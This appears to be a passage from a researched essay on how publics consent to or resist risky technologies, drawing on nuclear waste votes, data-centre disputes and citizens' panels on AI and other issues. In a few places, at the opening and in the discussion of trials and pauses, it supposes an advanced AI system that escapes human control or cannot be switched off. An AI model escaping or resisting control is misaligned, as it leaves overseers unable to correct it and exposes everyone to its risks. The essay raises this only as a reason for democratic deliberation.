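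Other features of technologies the public resisted would probably carry over to AI, such as slow or hidden harm, companies with money at stake, and people who have no way to opt out. Bauer observed that "Buying a computer is different from buying a nuclear power plant." People could adopt computers a little at a time, whereas a country either has reactors or does not. He thought this helped explain why resistance was strongest to nuclear power and weakest to information technology. In 1995 he wrote that artificial intelligence seemed to bother mainly intellectuals and academics. People can still choose whether and how much to use a chatbot, as they could with a home computer, but a system that might escape human control would put them at risk whether or not they used it.

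Delay is the obvious response to a failure that nobody could correct, but people have used past pauses very differently. The pause in leaded petrol ended after a short inquiry, and no programme of independent research followed. In 1975 American geneticists held back some of their own experiments while they worked out the dangers of splicing genes, then agreed on safety rules, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held its own review. Gene splicing turned out to be much safer than some geneticists had feared. They could take their time finding that out because the experiments were still in a few laboratories, whereas by 1972 lead was in nearly every petrol tank in America.

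## Whether people object to change or to having it imposed

According to a popular management slogan, people do not resist change, they resist being changed. If so, more people should accept a technology when they have more control over it. That control might be a personal choice, such as whether to buy a car; a shared veto, which lets a town or region stop a project; or only a hearing, where people speak and somebody else decides. A government gives up much less power by holding a hearing than by granting a veto, so it matters whether a hearing increases acceptance as much.

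### How much more risk people choose

The best-known estimate of how choice affects the risks people accept comes from Starr's 1969 paper *Social benefit versus technological risk*, which used accident records to infer how much risk Americans accepted in return for a benefit. Starr measured risk in deaths per person per hour of exposure, and benefit in dollars per person per year. He valued activities people chose, such as skiing, by what they spent on them, and those they didn't choose, such as living with electric power, by what the activity added to their income. For similar benefits, the voluntary risks were about 1,000 times as high as the involuntary ones, and Starr suggested that the public would accept a difference of that size.

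Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reworked the estimate from Starr's data. Starr's curve for involuntary risks rested on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Cars and airliners are odd examples of involuntary risks. Natural hazards have no benefit, so Starr had placed that point arbitrarily. He estimated the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, while another reasonable method gave about $100.

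When Otway and Cohen fitted curves to the points by computer, risk rose with roughly the 1.8th power of benefit for voluntary activities and the sixth power for involuntary ones. The curves cross, so the ratio of voluntary to involuntary risk is not constant, and doubling the benefit would shrink it about 18-fold. They thought personal control probably matters, but called any figure based on these data speculative.

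Starr's method also can't separate the effect of choice from the effects of other factors that usually accompany it. A skier knows the slope, can slow down, and will probably be the only person hurt in a fall. Someone living beside a chemical plant has none of these advantages, and might still fear the plant after voting to let it open.

### A Swiss village and its neighbours

Switzerland's search for a nuclear waste site came closer to a fair test. The waste company Nagra wanted to bury low- and intermediate-level waste under the Wellenberg, a mountain in the village of Wolfenschiessen in the canton of Nidwalden. In 1993 the economists Frey and Oberholzer-Gee interviewed about 300 people there, and 50.8% said they would accept the repository (*The Cost of Price Incentives*, 1997). When the question was repeated with a yearly payment of about $2,000 to $6,500 for every resident, acceptance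 fell to 24.6%, and raising the offer persuaded almost nobody else to accept.

Their explanation is that payment crowds out civic duty. Someone who agrees to host the waste because it has to go somewhere is doing the country a favour, and a fee turns the favour into a sale. The idea goes back to Richard Titmuss, who argued in 1970 that paying blood donors makes them less willing to give. Few respondents said they linked a large payment to greater danger at the site, which was another possible explanation. In *From the Price to the Crowding Effect*, Frey (1997) adds that the chance to vote in referendums tends to strengthen civic virtue. If so, letting people vote may strengthen this sense of duty.

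The real votes fit the theory less well. *Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg* reports that 63% of voters in Wolfenschiessen agreed to host the company that would build and run the repository. The village kept a majority in favour even though it stood to receive compensation and its neighbours did not. Perhaps a sum the village negotiates feels less like a bribe than one an interviewer mentions without warning.

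The canton also had a veto, which opponents had campaigned for, and its voters used it in June 1995. *Technical safety vs. public involvement* (2010) reports that about 52% of the canton's voters voted no, while 55% in Wolfenschiessen voted yes. In Dallenwil, the next village down the valley, more than 60% voted no. Dallenwil would have had the lorries and the noise, but Nagra had hardly involved it in the talks and had promised it no money. Residents there felt more unfairly treated than those elsewhere in the canton. This supports the claim that people object to having change imposed on them, but the host village was both involved in the talks and promised money, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

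Nagra and the canton then tried to fix the procedure. They extended compensation to every municipality, though the host village would still get far more. They made the waste retrievable, appointed independent experts with differing views, and asked permission only for an exploratory tunnel. In 2002 the canton voted no again, with 57.5% against, and so did Dallenwil, with 62.9% against.

In a 2007 survey of 532 residents, 6% of those who had voted no in 1995 said they had switched to yes in 2002, and 3% of those who had voted yes said they had switched to no. On those figures, the no vote should have fallen to about 50%. It rose, so either more opponents turned out the second time or some residents misremembered how they had voted. Some residents took the second vote as an affront because the canton had already decided the question. One opponent told the researchers about having second thoughts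 but being unable to voice them in public, because friends and business contacts would not understand.

In a third vote, in February 2011, 80% voted against the repository, according to Ballotpedia's *Nidwalden, Switzerland, Nuclear Waste Repository Question (2011)*. The Fukushima accident cannot explain that result, since it happened a month later. By then, a change in federal law had taken away the canton's veto, which may have angered people who had fought for it. But the 1995 and 2002 results are hard to explain as objections to having the repository imposed, because voters had a real veto and a steadily better offer, and most still did not want it.

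### Finland, Sweden and Nevada

Finnish law gives municipalities a veto over nuclear waste. Eurajoki already had the Olkiluoto nuclear power station when its council voted 20 to 7 in January 2000 to approve a repository for used fuel. A working party had met 21 times over the two years before the vote. Finland licensed the repository in October 2026, and World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) calls it the first in the world to reach that point. The developer must still complete tests and inspections and has given no opening date, according to ABC Color's *Finlandia autoriza la apertura del primer almacén permanente de residuos nucleares* (2026).

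Sweden also gives municipalities a veto. SKB, the company developing the Swedish repository, announced in *Historic decision* that Östhammar council had agreed to a site at Forsmark, next to another nuclear power station. In a local poll earlier that year, 82% of respondents were in favour (IOM3's *Sweden*). The environmental group MKG objected in *Östhammars community tells the government they accept the repository for spent fuel* that councillors had agreed on inadequate evidence, because scientists still disagreed about whether the copper canisters would last. If the group was right, Östhammar was free to refuse the repository but lacked the evidence to make an informed choice.

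The United States tried to choose a site for its nuclear waste without local consent. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to investigate. Nevada's governor rejected it in 2002, and Congress overruled him. The state kept opposing the project, the federal government gave it up around 2010, and no waste ever went there.

These cases differ in more than consent. People in Eurajoki and Östhammar had lived beside reactors for decades and depended on them for jobs. Nevada had no nuclear power station, though it had a long history of nuclear bomb tests. Nye County, which contains Yucca Mountain, supported the repository, as Wolfenschiessen supported the one in Switzerland. A government that promises "local consent" therefore has to decide how large an area counts as local. A small area near the site may get most of the jobs and money, while people further away see only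 the risk.

SKB had earlier looked at two northern Swedish municipalities, Storuman and Malå, and withdrew after residents voted no in 1995 and 1997. A veto probably works largely by sending developers to places that are already willing. There is less evidence that it persuades unwilling ones. That is still a good way to choose a waste site, but it can't be copied for a technology whose risks fall on everyone, because those risks can't be moved to a willing place.

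### A hearing without a veto

Experiments on fair procedure can separate the effect of being heard from the effect of the result. In a 1990 study by the psychologist Allan Lind and two colleagues, an experimenter set students a work target. Students who could comment before the experimenter chose the target thought the procedure fairest. Those who could comment only when it was too late to change the target still thought the procedure fairer than students who could not comment at all.

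In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), Fulay, Ravi and colleagues tested losers' consent, the willingness of people who lose a vote to accept the result as legitimate. They asked 181 American online workers to vote on three proposals, including a $30 minimum wage, then told all of them that each decision had gone against them. An AI system had earlier interviewed about half of the participants for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. About half, including some of those interviewed, explored a display of other participants' views and listened to recordings of the experiences behind those views.

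The display raised trust in the decisions by about 0.7 standard deviations, a large effect. Its effect on willingness to abide by them was half as big and less certain, and it did not noticeably change support for the policies. The interview made people feel more heard but did not clearly increase their trust. Among people who had been interviewed, the display raised trust by only about 0.2 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interview gave people a stake in the result, so they took losing harder. A government that consults people at length and then decides against them could get the same reaction.

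The researchers had also chosen the profiles in the display so that most people seemed to be on the winning side. Both the decision and the majority were invented. Participants may have trusted the decision because it seemed to have majority support, rather than because they understood their opponents better. A minister could use a similar display to win acceptance for something she had decided alone, so a rise in trust is poor evidence that a procedure was fair.

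People may also care less about who decides than the imposition claim suggests. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment on AI regulation, participants cared much less about who wrote the rules than about what the rules aimed to do, though neither governments nor companies would have given them a say.

### Data centres

Many Americans now face local decisions about AI data centres. Birnbaum, in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*, reports that 65% opposed having one in their community in Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll. Their main complaints were about electricity, water and noise, and would apply however fairly the council decided. But Quinnipiac asked opponents about only those three reasons, so the poll could not have detected anger at having no say.

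Residents of Tucson, Arizona, showed such anger in 2025. County officials had signed secrecy agreements about who would use a planned data centre called Project Blue, and the county agreed to sell the land before most residents knew much about the project. The city then held crowded public meetings, and in August its council unanimously refused to annex the site, a step that would have given it city water. The developer went ahead outside the city limits with a design that would need far less water, but campaigners still opposed it. They may have distrusted the developer by then, or had other objections, such as the data centre's electricity use.

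Residents of Prince William County, Virginia, got a hearing of about 27 hours in December 2023 on a plan for a huge complex of data centres beside a Civil War battlefield. The county board then approved the plan. Opponents went to court, and in August 2025 a judge cancelled the approval because the county had not given proper public notice. The opponents won on a procedural flaw, but they would almost certainly have fought the project even if the county had given proper notice.

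Two disputes can't show what usually happens, since a data centre that a town approves after a quiet hearing rarely makes national news. It is also hard to judge whether payment reduces opposition. Microsoft promised in January 2026 to pay enough for power that its data centres would not raise other customers' bills, and national opposition to local data centres grew in the following months. But that was one company's promise, and many people may not have heard of it or believed it. Surveys suggest that safeguards can win support, though how much depends on the alternative. To find out what works, researchers would have to compare projects that differed in only one respect, such as whether residents could vote.

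The Wellenberg votes suggest that a data centre could put neighbouring towns in Dallenwil's position. It pays taxes to the place that hosts it, but it may raise electricity prices across a whole region.

### Whether using a product is consent

Defenders of AI companies can argue that the public has already consented to the technology, because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots and nobody has to.

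Starr reasoned similarly about cars. Nearly everyone took up driving as it became safer, and he thought the remaining risk probably reflected "a true societal judgement" about what was acceptable. Otway and Cohen replied that car travel had grown about sevenfold while real disposable income grew about fourfold. People may have driven more simply because they could afford to. They also had imperfect information, and statistics on how many people drive do not show what those drivers believed about the danger.

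Philosophers had the same argument about governments. John Locke held in 1689 that people tacitly consent to a country's laws just by traveling on its roads. David Hume answered in 1748 that a man carried onto a ship while asleep doesn't consent to the captain's rule by staying aboard, if his only alternative is to jump into the sea. A worker whose employer requires her to use a chatbot is in something like that man's position, while someone who opens one at home to plan a holiday has clearly agreed to something.

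People who choose to use AI agree only to their own use of it, though. Similarly, a passenger who buys an air ticket accepts the risk of that flight, but has not agreed to a new runway and can't agree to one on behalf of the people who live beside it. In Annenberg's survey early in 2026, 67% of adults had used AI at least a few times in the past month and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate it, so at least 32% did both. Their use is good evidence that they find the product worth having, but it doesn't show that they accept the rules under which companies develop it.

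Eager adoption is also a problem for the claim that people object to having change imposed on them. Nobody held a vote on smartphones or chatbots, and most people took to them without complaint. Each buyer had a personal choice, which may be all the say that most people want in a product they like. Personal choice can't explain the reaction to leaded petrol, because the people who breathed the fumes had none, yet few of them protested until the harm became widely known decades later. Being left out of a decision probably causes resistance mainly when people can also see that the decision harms them.

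### Restrictions as impositions

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that when people feel someone is threatening a freedom they have, they become motivated to restore it. He called this reactance. It can make a forbidden thing seem more attractive, and it could explain why people would object to having a change imposed on them rather than to the change itself.

Some of the best evidence for reactance comes from the Miami area's 1972 ban on detergents containing phosphates, which pollute water. Michael Mazis and his colleagues found that women there rated phosphate detergents as more effective than women in Tampa did, where the detergents were still on sale. The detergents had not changed, so the ban itself may have improved people's opinion of them, although the two cities could have differed in other ways.

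David Wood expects people to accept limits on AI more readily if the same limits bind everyone and nobody gains by breaking them (Transpolitica). That may help, but the Miami ban also applied to everyone. Wood also wants people to see that the rules won't delay any truly beneficial product. No government could honestly promise this about a long halt to AI research, because the halt might well delay a useful medicine.

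Reactance concerns freedoms people already have. Taking away a chatbot someone uses every day should therefore provoke more anger than stopping companies from building a more powerful one that nobody has tried. The polls loosely fit this prediction. In September 2026, more Americans supported a pause on advanced models than opposed it, while in Verasight's June survey fewer than one in five chose a ban on using AI. But the questions were very different, and people may simply think today's systems are less dangerous than future ones.

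People can also come to like a restriction they never asked for. In January 2006 Stockholm began charging drivers to enter the city centre, although the mayor had promised before her election not to. Only about a third of residents had supported the charge beforehand. Traffic fell, and after a seven-month trial just over half of the city's voters chose to keep it. As at the Wellenberg, support was lower among neighbours. Most of the surrounding towns that held their own votes opposed the charge, which their residents had to pay to drive into the city.

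Whether a government halts or permits an advanced AI system that might escape control, it imposes on someone, because a halt binds people who want the technology and permission exposes people who would have refused the risk. Stockholm introduced its congestion charge as a trial with a fixed end and held a vote afterwards. That approach would suit a temporary limit on AI, which a government can lift if voters dislike it. It would suit the release of a dangerous system much less well, because the government might be unable to switch the system off when the trial ended, whereas Stockholm could switch off its charge.

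## What citizens conclude after study and discussion

A mini-public gives a few dozen or a few hundred citizens the time and information that poll respondents lack, then asks what they think. Their answers should be closer to considered judgement than poll results are, but the group is small, and someone has to choose its members, the question and the briefing.

### From the invitation to the final vote

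The organisers usually invite thousands of people picked at random. From those who volunteer, they choose a group that matches the population in traits such as age, sex, region and education. Members read a briefing that people on different sides have checked for balance. They discuss it in small groups, decide what they still want to know, and question experts who disagree with one another. Longer mini-publics repeat these steps several times.

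The members of a citizens' assembly end by writing recommendations together and voting on them. The political scientist James Fishkin devised a different method, the deliberative poll, in which members fill in the same questionnaire privately at the start and at the end. They don't have to reach agreement, and the organisers report how the answers changed.

Fishkin's centre at Stanford University tells its moderators not to give opinions, take a show of hands or push for consensus, according to *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026). These rules protect members from pressure to conform. The centre also tells moderators not to correct false statements, so a mistake can last until another member, the briefing or an expert corrects it.

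People may change their minds during a deliberative poll because of something in the news, so careful organisers also survey a control group that does not take part. The format may matter less than one would expect. In a Finnish experiment that Gelauff and colleagues describe, researchers randomly assigned people to meet in person with a moderator, by video with a moderator, or on Stanford's online platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups.

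Deliberative polls can bring political opponents closer together. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) looked at four American polls from 2019 to 2023 and found that the average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. They then had 4,088 people discuss the same 65 proposals with AI chatbots. The chats tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the polls had, but did not narrow the party gap. Perhaps people move towards the other party's views mainly when they meet its supporters.

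Hewitt and colleagues treat deliberative polls as the standard for judging whether a chatbot's influence is healthy. That assumes the changes in participants' opinions during a deliberative poll are improvements. A before-and-after questionnaire cannot show whether opinions improved, or whether discussion, rather than the briefing alone, changed them.

### Gene splicing in Cambridge

In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory for gene-splicing experiments that needed the second-highest level of containment. Some Harvard biologists objected, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci held crowded hearings. In July the Cambridge city council banned such experiments for three months, and it later extended the ban. The city manager appointed a board of residents to judge whether the experiments would endanger public health.

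The board's eight members included a heating-oil dealer, a structural engineer, a doctor and a nun who worked at a hospital. None of them did gene-splicing research. They met for about four months, heard some 75 hours of testimony and staged a mock trial in which scientists from the two sides cross-examined each other. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under the federal guidelines, with extra local safeguards such as a city biohazards committee and a requirement that laboratories check whether altered organisms were escaping or surviving outside. The council made the recommendations law in February.

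Here laypeople understood a technical dispute well enough to add specific precautions to the rules federal experts had written. The precautions didn't drive the industry away, since Cambridge later became a centre of biotechnology. But the city manager picked the eight members himself, so the board shows only what selected residents could do. Nobody recorded the members' views at the start, so it is impossible to say how far the evidence changed them.

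### GM Nation

The British government paid for GM Nation, a national debate on GM crops that was meant to include everyone, and left an independent board to run it. In the summer of 2003, about 20,000 people went to some 675 meetings, most of them organised by local groups, and people returned about 37,000 questionnaires. Of those who filled one in, 54% never wanted GM crops grown in Britain, and only 2% would accept them whatever the circumstances.

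Anyone could attend a meeting or send in a form, so people who already had strong views were the most likely to take part. The board had expected this, so it also recruited 77 people with a range of backgrounds and no active involvement in the issue, and divided them into ten groups. Each group met twice, with two weeks in between for members to read about GM crops and discuss them with others.

The recruited groups were at first less hostile than the people at the open meetings, and much less sure of their views. By their second meeting they were more willing to believe that GM technology could help medicine and poor countries, but they were also more worried about its risks, and more of them opposed growing the crops soon. This fits poorly with the deficit model, since learning more made them warier.

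The researchers who evaluated the debate also commissioned a survey of about 1,400 people. About 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% were neither for nor against. Opponents outnumbered supporters, as they did at the open meetings, but public opinion was far less settled than the meetings suggested. A minister who had seen only the 37,000 forms would have missed the large group who took neither side.

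The government did not adopt the public's verdict. In March 2004 it said there was no scientific case for a general ban and decided crop by crop, relying on field trials of the effects on wildlife. It refused GM beet and oilseed rape and approved one type of maize with conditions. Its developer, Bayer, gave up on the maize within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic, so the opponents still got the result they wanted.

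### Two reactors in South Korea

South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, had pledged to scrap two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, but construction was more than a quarter complete by the time he took office in 2017. His government suspended the work, gave the question to an independent committee, and promised to respect the answer. Interviewers telephoned 20,006 people, and 5,981 of them were willing to join a panel. The committee drew 500 who matched the full sample in age, sex and opinion on the reactors, and 471 stayed to the end.

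Panel members answered four questionnaires. The second, given at an orientation day in September, tested what they knew. The other three asked which side they were on, and were given before the panel began, after a month of study materials and lectures, and after three days together in October. The last row of the table is from Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*.

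| Answer | Wave 1: before information | Wave 3: after study | Wave 4: after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume construction | 36.6% | 44.7% | 57.2% |
| Halt construction | 27.6% | 30.7% | 39.4% |
| Undecided | 35.8% | 24.6% | 3.3% |
| Resume, among those choosing a side | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |

Support for the reactors rose by about 21 points, support for halting them rose by about 12, and the balance between the two sides hardly changed. The panel mainly helped undecided people make up their minds, and they split in nearly the same proportions as everyone else. The committee has not released each member's later answers, so outsiders cannot tell how many people switched sides and offset one another.

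On this issue, a good poll that let people say "undecided" would have predicted the panel's verdict quite well. But the government learned from the panel that the third of people without a view would not overturn the majority after studying the question. On average, panel members answered about three of eight factual questions correctly at the orientation and about six at the end.

When the committee removed the "undecided" option, 59.5% of the panel chose to resume work and 40.5% to halt it. Moon accepted the result within days, although it went against his campaign promise, and work restarted. A narrower majority, 53%, also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power, and the government cited this in support of its phase-out policy.

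### Simulated panels

A panel like South Korea's takes months and is expensive, so governments and companies may be tempted to simulate one. Jang and colleagues tried this with six AI language models. For each model they created 498 artificial citizens, each with the age, sex, province, occupation and party of a real person who had answered the first Shin-Kori survey. The artificial citizens read summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in groups of six.

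The simulation did not match the real panel at any stage. Before participants received any information, support for resuming construction among those choosing a side ranged from 29% to 89% across the models, compared with 57% in the real panel. Reading the summaries reduced support in five of the six models, while the real panel's support rose slightly. All six simulated panels ended with a majority for halting construction, even though the models stated the real outcome correctly when the researchers asked them directly.

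When the researchers kept agents in the simulated debates from seeing what the others wrote, the final results differed by nine points at most. The agents' opinions mostly changed without anybody persuading them. Because the agents gave reasons and replied to one another, a policymaker who read only the transcripts could easily mistake the debates for real deliberation.

The test was hard because the agents had only five facts about each person and a much more limited discussion than the real one, which lasted three days. Jang and colleagues think such simulations may still be useful for finding arguments that a briefing should cover. Their comparison would be worth making with humans too, since few organisers check whether members would have changed their minds just as much by studying the briefing alone at home.

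### Consultations that companies run

Meta has paid for some of the largest deliberative polls ever held. More than 6,300 people in 32 countries took part in one about the company's virtual worlds in December 2022, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*. In October 2023, 1,545 people in four countries discussed AI chatbots. Meta reported that most of them accepted chatbots that behave like humans, as long as users know they are talking to a chatbot.

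Hewitt and colleagues reused six topics from the chatbot forum, including how human-like a chatbot should be, which sources it should use and how far it should adapt to each user. All six concern how the product should behave, not whether a company should release it. The forum also gave each person less than four hours of scheduled discussion, compared with three days in South Korea.

In November 2025 Meta and other companies, including Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal, held a forum on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user) with 503 participants from the United States and India. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports that participants supported agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks but were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more willing to let an agent act on its own if the user had to give final approval. These sensible distinctions are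 evidence that ordinary people can separate one use of AI from another. But the summary does not give figures for how views changed or name any product that the companies changed as a result. The guiding questions, on how people should use agents and where they see the most value, also presupposed that there would be agents.

Stanford CDDRL's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* names the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, as an adviser to that forum. In 2023 the same group had helped Anthropic ask about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Anthropic trains its models with a "constitution", a written list of principles, and called the experiment Collective Constitutional AI. Participants voted on one another's statements and could add their own, producing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes.

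The resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution. The two models were about equally capable, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test. Anthropic later added a principle on respect for people with disabilities to the constitution of its Claude 3 models and credited this research. The effect was small, but outsiders can identify it, which they can't do for most company consultations.

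Collective Constitutional AI was not a mini-public, however. Anthropic screened for people with some familiarity with AI, and the participants got no balanced briefing, questioned no experts and never talked to each other. The result is therefore closer to an open-ended opinion poll than to considered judgement.

### AI in public services

In the best-controlled test, Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues held a deliberative poll in Norway in 2022 on AI in the public sector. Participants considered whether officials should use AI to help decide where to settle refugees, which jobseekers to put on employment schemes, and which prisoners to parole. Those who discussed these uses became more supportive of them.

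According to Gelauff and colleagues, the researchers compared two groups of participants who discussed different topics at the event. Everyone in both groups had chosen to take part, so self-selection can't explain the difference between the groups. It can still limit how far the result applies to people who would not have come.

The Norwegian result supports the deficit model, which holds that people oppose a technology because they don't understand it, while the results from GM Nation's recruited groups count against it. Both results make sense if people's views depend more on what they learn than on how much they learn. A Norwegian who hears exactly how software would match refugees to towns may find it less alarming than "AI", but a Briton who reads about GM crops may learn of risks she had never considered. A company or ministry should therefore not assume that a well-informed public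 will support its plans.

### Panels in Belgium and Switzerland

Belgium's government organised a panel of 60 citizens on AI while the country held the presidency of the Council of the European Union in early 2024. It asked them three broad questions: how AI should develop in Europe, what the risks and opportunities were, and what European institutions and companies should focus on for the next five years. The panel met over three weekends between February and April.

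The Belgian presidency's report on the panel, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), describes the process. On the first day, members tried out or watched 15 uses of AI, in fields from health to defence. Experts then answered members' written questions instead of opening with lectures that might have steered them. On the second weekend, members worked through themes they had chosen. On the third, other experts criticised the drafts before members voted on nine key messages.

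The panel wanted AI to "help people without replacing them". It asked for heavy investment in European AI and training for workers, and it warned that a few mostly foreign companies held too much power. Nearly everyone approved each message. Two members questioned whether the panel knew enough about economics to comment on it, and one abstained because he felt he had been unable to take much part in the discussion.

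Members rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5 before and after:

| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| There are many useful applications for AI | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Citizens drawn by lot can develop a vision on complex issues | 3.8 | 4.4 |

These are big changes, but without a control group it is unclear whether the panel caused them. The answers on jobs are also puzzling. After the panel, members mostly rejected the idea that AI threatens employment, yet the report they approved lists rising unemployment and lost pay among the risks. They may have believed that the right policies would prevent both. Or their questionnaire answers may have reflected the good mood at the end of a friendly weekend, and the report may be a better guide to what they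 thought.

It is hard to find any action that resulted from the panel. Belgian FPS Foreign Affairs' *Citizen's panel on AI issues* quotes the prime minister telling the members, "Now it is up to us to continue the work", but records no specific commitment. The panel also came too late to affect the EU's main law on AI, which negotiators had finished before the members produced anything. Press Club Brussels noted that the law did not sufficiently cover two of the panel's concerns, deepfakes and AI's effect on the environment. Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* calls the panel's messages "a general direction to follow". Governments can easily praise advice this general, and it is difficult to prove that they have ignored it.

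French-speaking Switzerland held a similar assembly in November 2025. Forty people met for four days at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, where they chose five issues themselves and wrote 20 proposals. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that they asked for a federal AI office, long-term research funding, labels for work made by humans and help for people changing careers. These proposals are more specific than the Belgian messages, so it will be easier to see whether the Swiss government acts on them.

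Taiwan offers a clearer case of influence. In March 2024 its digital ministry held an online deliberation on AI and false information, which had 468 participants according to Gelauff and colleagues. That July, parliament passed an anti-fraud law that requires online platforms to verify who is paying for advertisements. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, credits the participants with the idea. Fake advertisements were already a national scandal, though, so parliament might have acted anyway.

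### Catastrophe and the pace of development

Organisers have rarely, if ever, asked people chosen by lot whether companies should slow or stop the development of more powerful AI. The Swiss assembly came close to the question when its members wrote that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics" and asked for limits on AI systems' power to make decisions on their own. In the survey before the assembly, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. But the assembly's five issues were the role of the state, education, work, traceability and responsible practices.

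Members may have left the subject out even if they took the danger seriously. They had four days to write proposals for a small country, and may have preferred things its government can do. A panel in the United States, where the leading companies are, could have less reason to leave the subject out.

Gelauff and colleagues list a November 2025 deliberation on "Frontier AI" (the most advanced systems) and "AI wearables", with 600 participants in India and the United States. Meta organised it with Stanford. The report (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026) concentrates on wearables such as AI glasses, and no chapter covers how fast companies should develop frontier systems.

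People at the Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied were asked about extinction, but the event was not a mini-public, because the audience chose to come and the main speaker argued for one side.

A mini-public could not settle how likely a catastrophe is, since specialists can't either. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to judging how much risk a society should accept in pursuit of what it values. Members could answer conditional questions, such as whether they would support a five-year halt if the chance of disaster were one in 1,000, or one in ten. A government could use the answers no matter which experts it came to believe. The Korean design would suit this well, because participants answered surveys before and after hearing both sides and could remain undecided until the end.

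A panel takes months to organise, and AI may have changed by the time the panel reports. For this reason, Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls for a standing assembly in Britain. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would select three constitutions for AI models, and the federal government would buy only models that follow one of them. A standing body could respond faster than a new panel, but after two years its members would know far more about AI than other citizens, and AI companies could identify and lobby them.

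### Who sets the question

Organisers can decide much of the result in advance by choosing what to ask. Meta asked how chatbots should behave, and South Korea's government asked about two half-built reactors after builders had spent a great deal on them. In October 2025, Stanford held a deliberative poll on a Colorado law, with 202 participants from across the country, 52 from Colorado and separate control groups. It covered software that helps decide who gets a job, a home or medical treatment, and left out the generative AI behind chatbots (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*).

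Someone has to limit the subject, because people can't study everything in a weekend. Defenders of mini-publics reply that organisers can share this power, as the Belgians and Swiss did by letting members choose their themes. The board of GM Nation also held workshops beforehand to find out which questions the public wanted to discuss. But giving members this freedom can make their conclusions less specific. The Belgian organisers deliberately left out technical explanations of AI because they saw the members' expertise as social and human, and the members produced nine broad messages. The Cambridge board, which had a narrow question and months of technical testimony, wrote rules that a city could enforce.

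Commercial sponsors are a greater worry than governments because they can also keep subjects off the agenda. It would help if a company let its critics write half the questions and published the questions before the event.

### Who accepts the invitation

Most people who receive an invitation to a mini-public ignore it or say no:

| Panel | People approached | Willing to join | Final panel |
|---|---|---|---|
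| Belgium, 2024 | 16,200 | 1,170 (7%) | 60 |
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 7,000 | 177 (3%) | 40 |
| South Korea, 2017 | 20,006 | 5,981 (30%) | 471 |

The Korean rate looks better partly because it counts only people who had already agreed to a telephone interview. In Switzerland, 734 people filled in the questionnaire that came with the invitation. Those willing to attend were more likely to have a degree (49%, compared with 44% of the 734) and less likely to place themselves on the right (7%, compared with 11%). The organisers corrected for such differences when they drew the final 40, of whom 38% had a degree and 8% were on the right.

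Organisers can correct a panel's imbalances only on traits they measure. The Belgian panel roughly matched the country in sex and region, and deliberately included extra young people. But its members rated "many useful applications" 4.9 out of 5 on average before the first session. People who doubted that AI was useful had apparently not taken part. The Korean committee avoided this problem by matching its panel to the wider public's opinions on the reactors. Organisers of a panel on AI could do the same by asking one question in the invitation, such as whether AI makes people more concerned or excited, and using the answers in the draw.

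### Whether the wider public agrees

Most citizens will not have studied what the panel studied, so they may reject its conclusions. In Ontario in 2007, a citizens' assembly backed a new voting system by 94 votes to 8, and 63% of voters then rejected it in a referendum. In Ireland, 64% of a citizens' assembly voted in 2017 to allow abortion without restriction as to reason, and 66% of voters agreed the next year to lift the constitutional ban. The Irish had argued about abortion for decades, whereas many Ontarians had barely heard of the proposed voting system. Voters may be similarly unfamiliar with a panel's proposals on AI policy.

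Defenders can answer that a panel is supposed to differ from the public, because it shows what people would think if they knew more. That is a good reason for a government to listen to the panel, but not to treat its conclusions as everyone's consent. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes "consent assemblies", in which randomly chosen people would decide, on behalf of everyone affected, whether to let companies collect data. This might protect people better than having them click through notices they don't read, but an assembly would still need legal authority to bind people who were not on it.

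### Whether sponsors act on the result

Of the cases above, Cambridge and South Korea made the clearest use of their panels. Both had paused the activity under review until the panel finished, and it could not restart without a decision. The South Korean government had also promised beforehand to follow its panel's conclusion. Belgium had no pending decision and had made no such promise.

Governments may not follow citizens' recommendations even after promising to do so. French President Emmanuel Macron said he would pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others. In 2021 the members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. In November 2026 about 150 EU citizens presented 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy, after discussing subjects that included AI. According to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens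 demand tougher safeguards for democracy*, the European Commission says the recommendations will inform its work, which does not commit it to adopting any of them.

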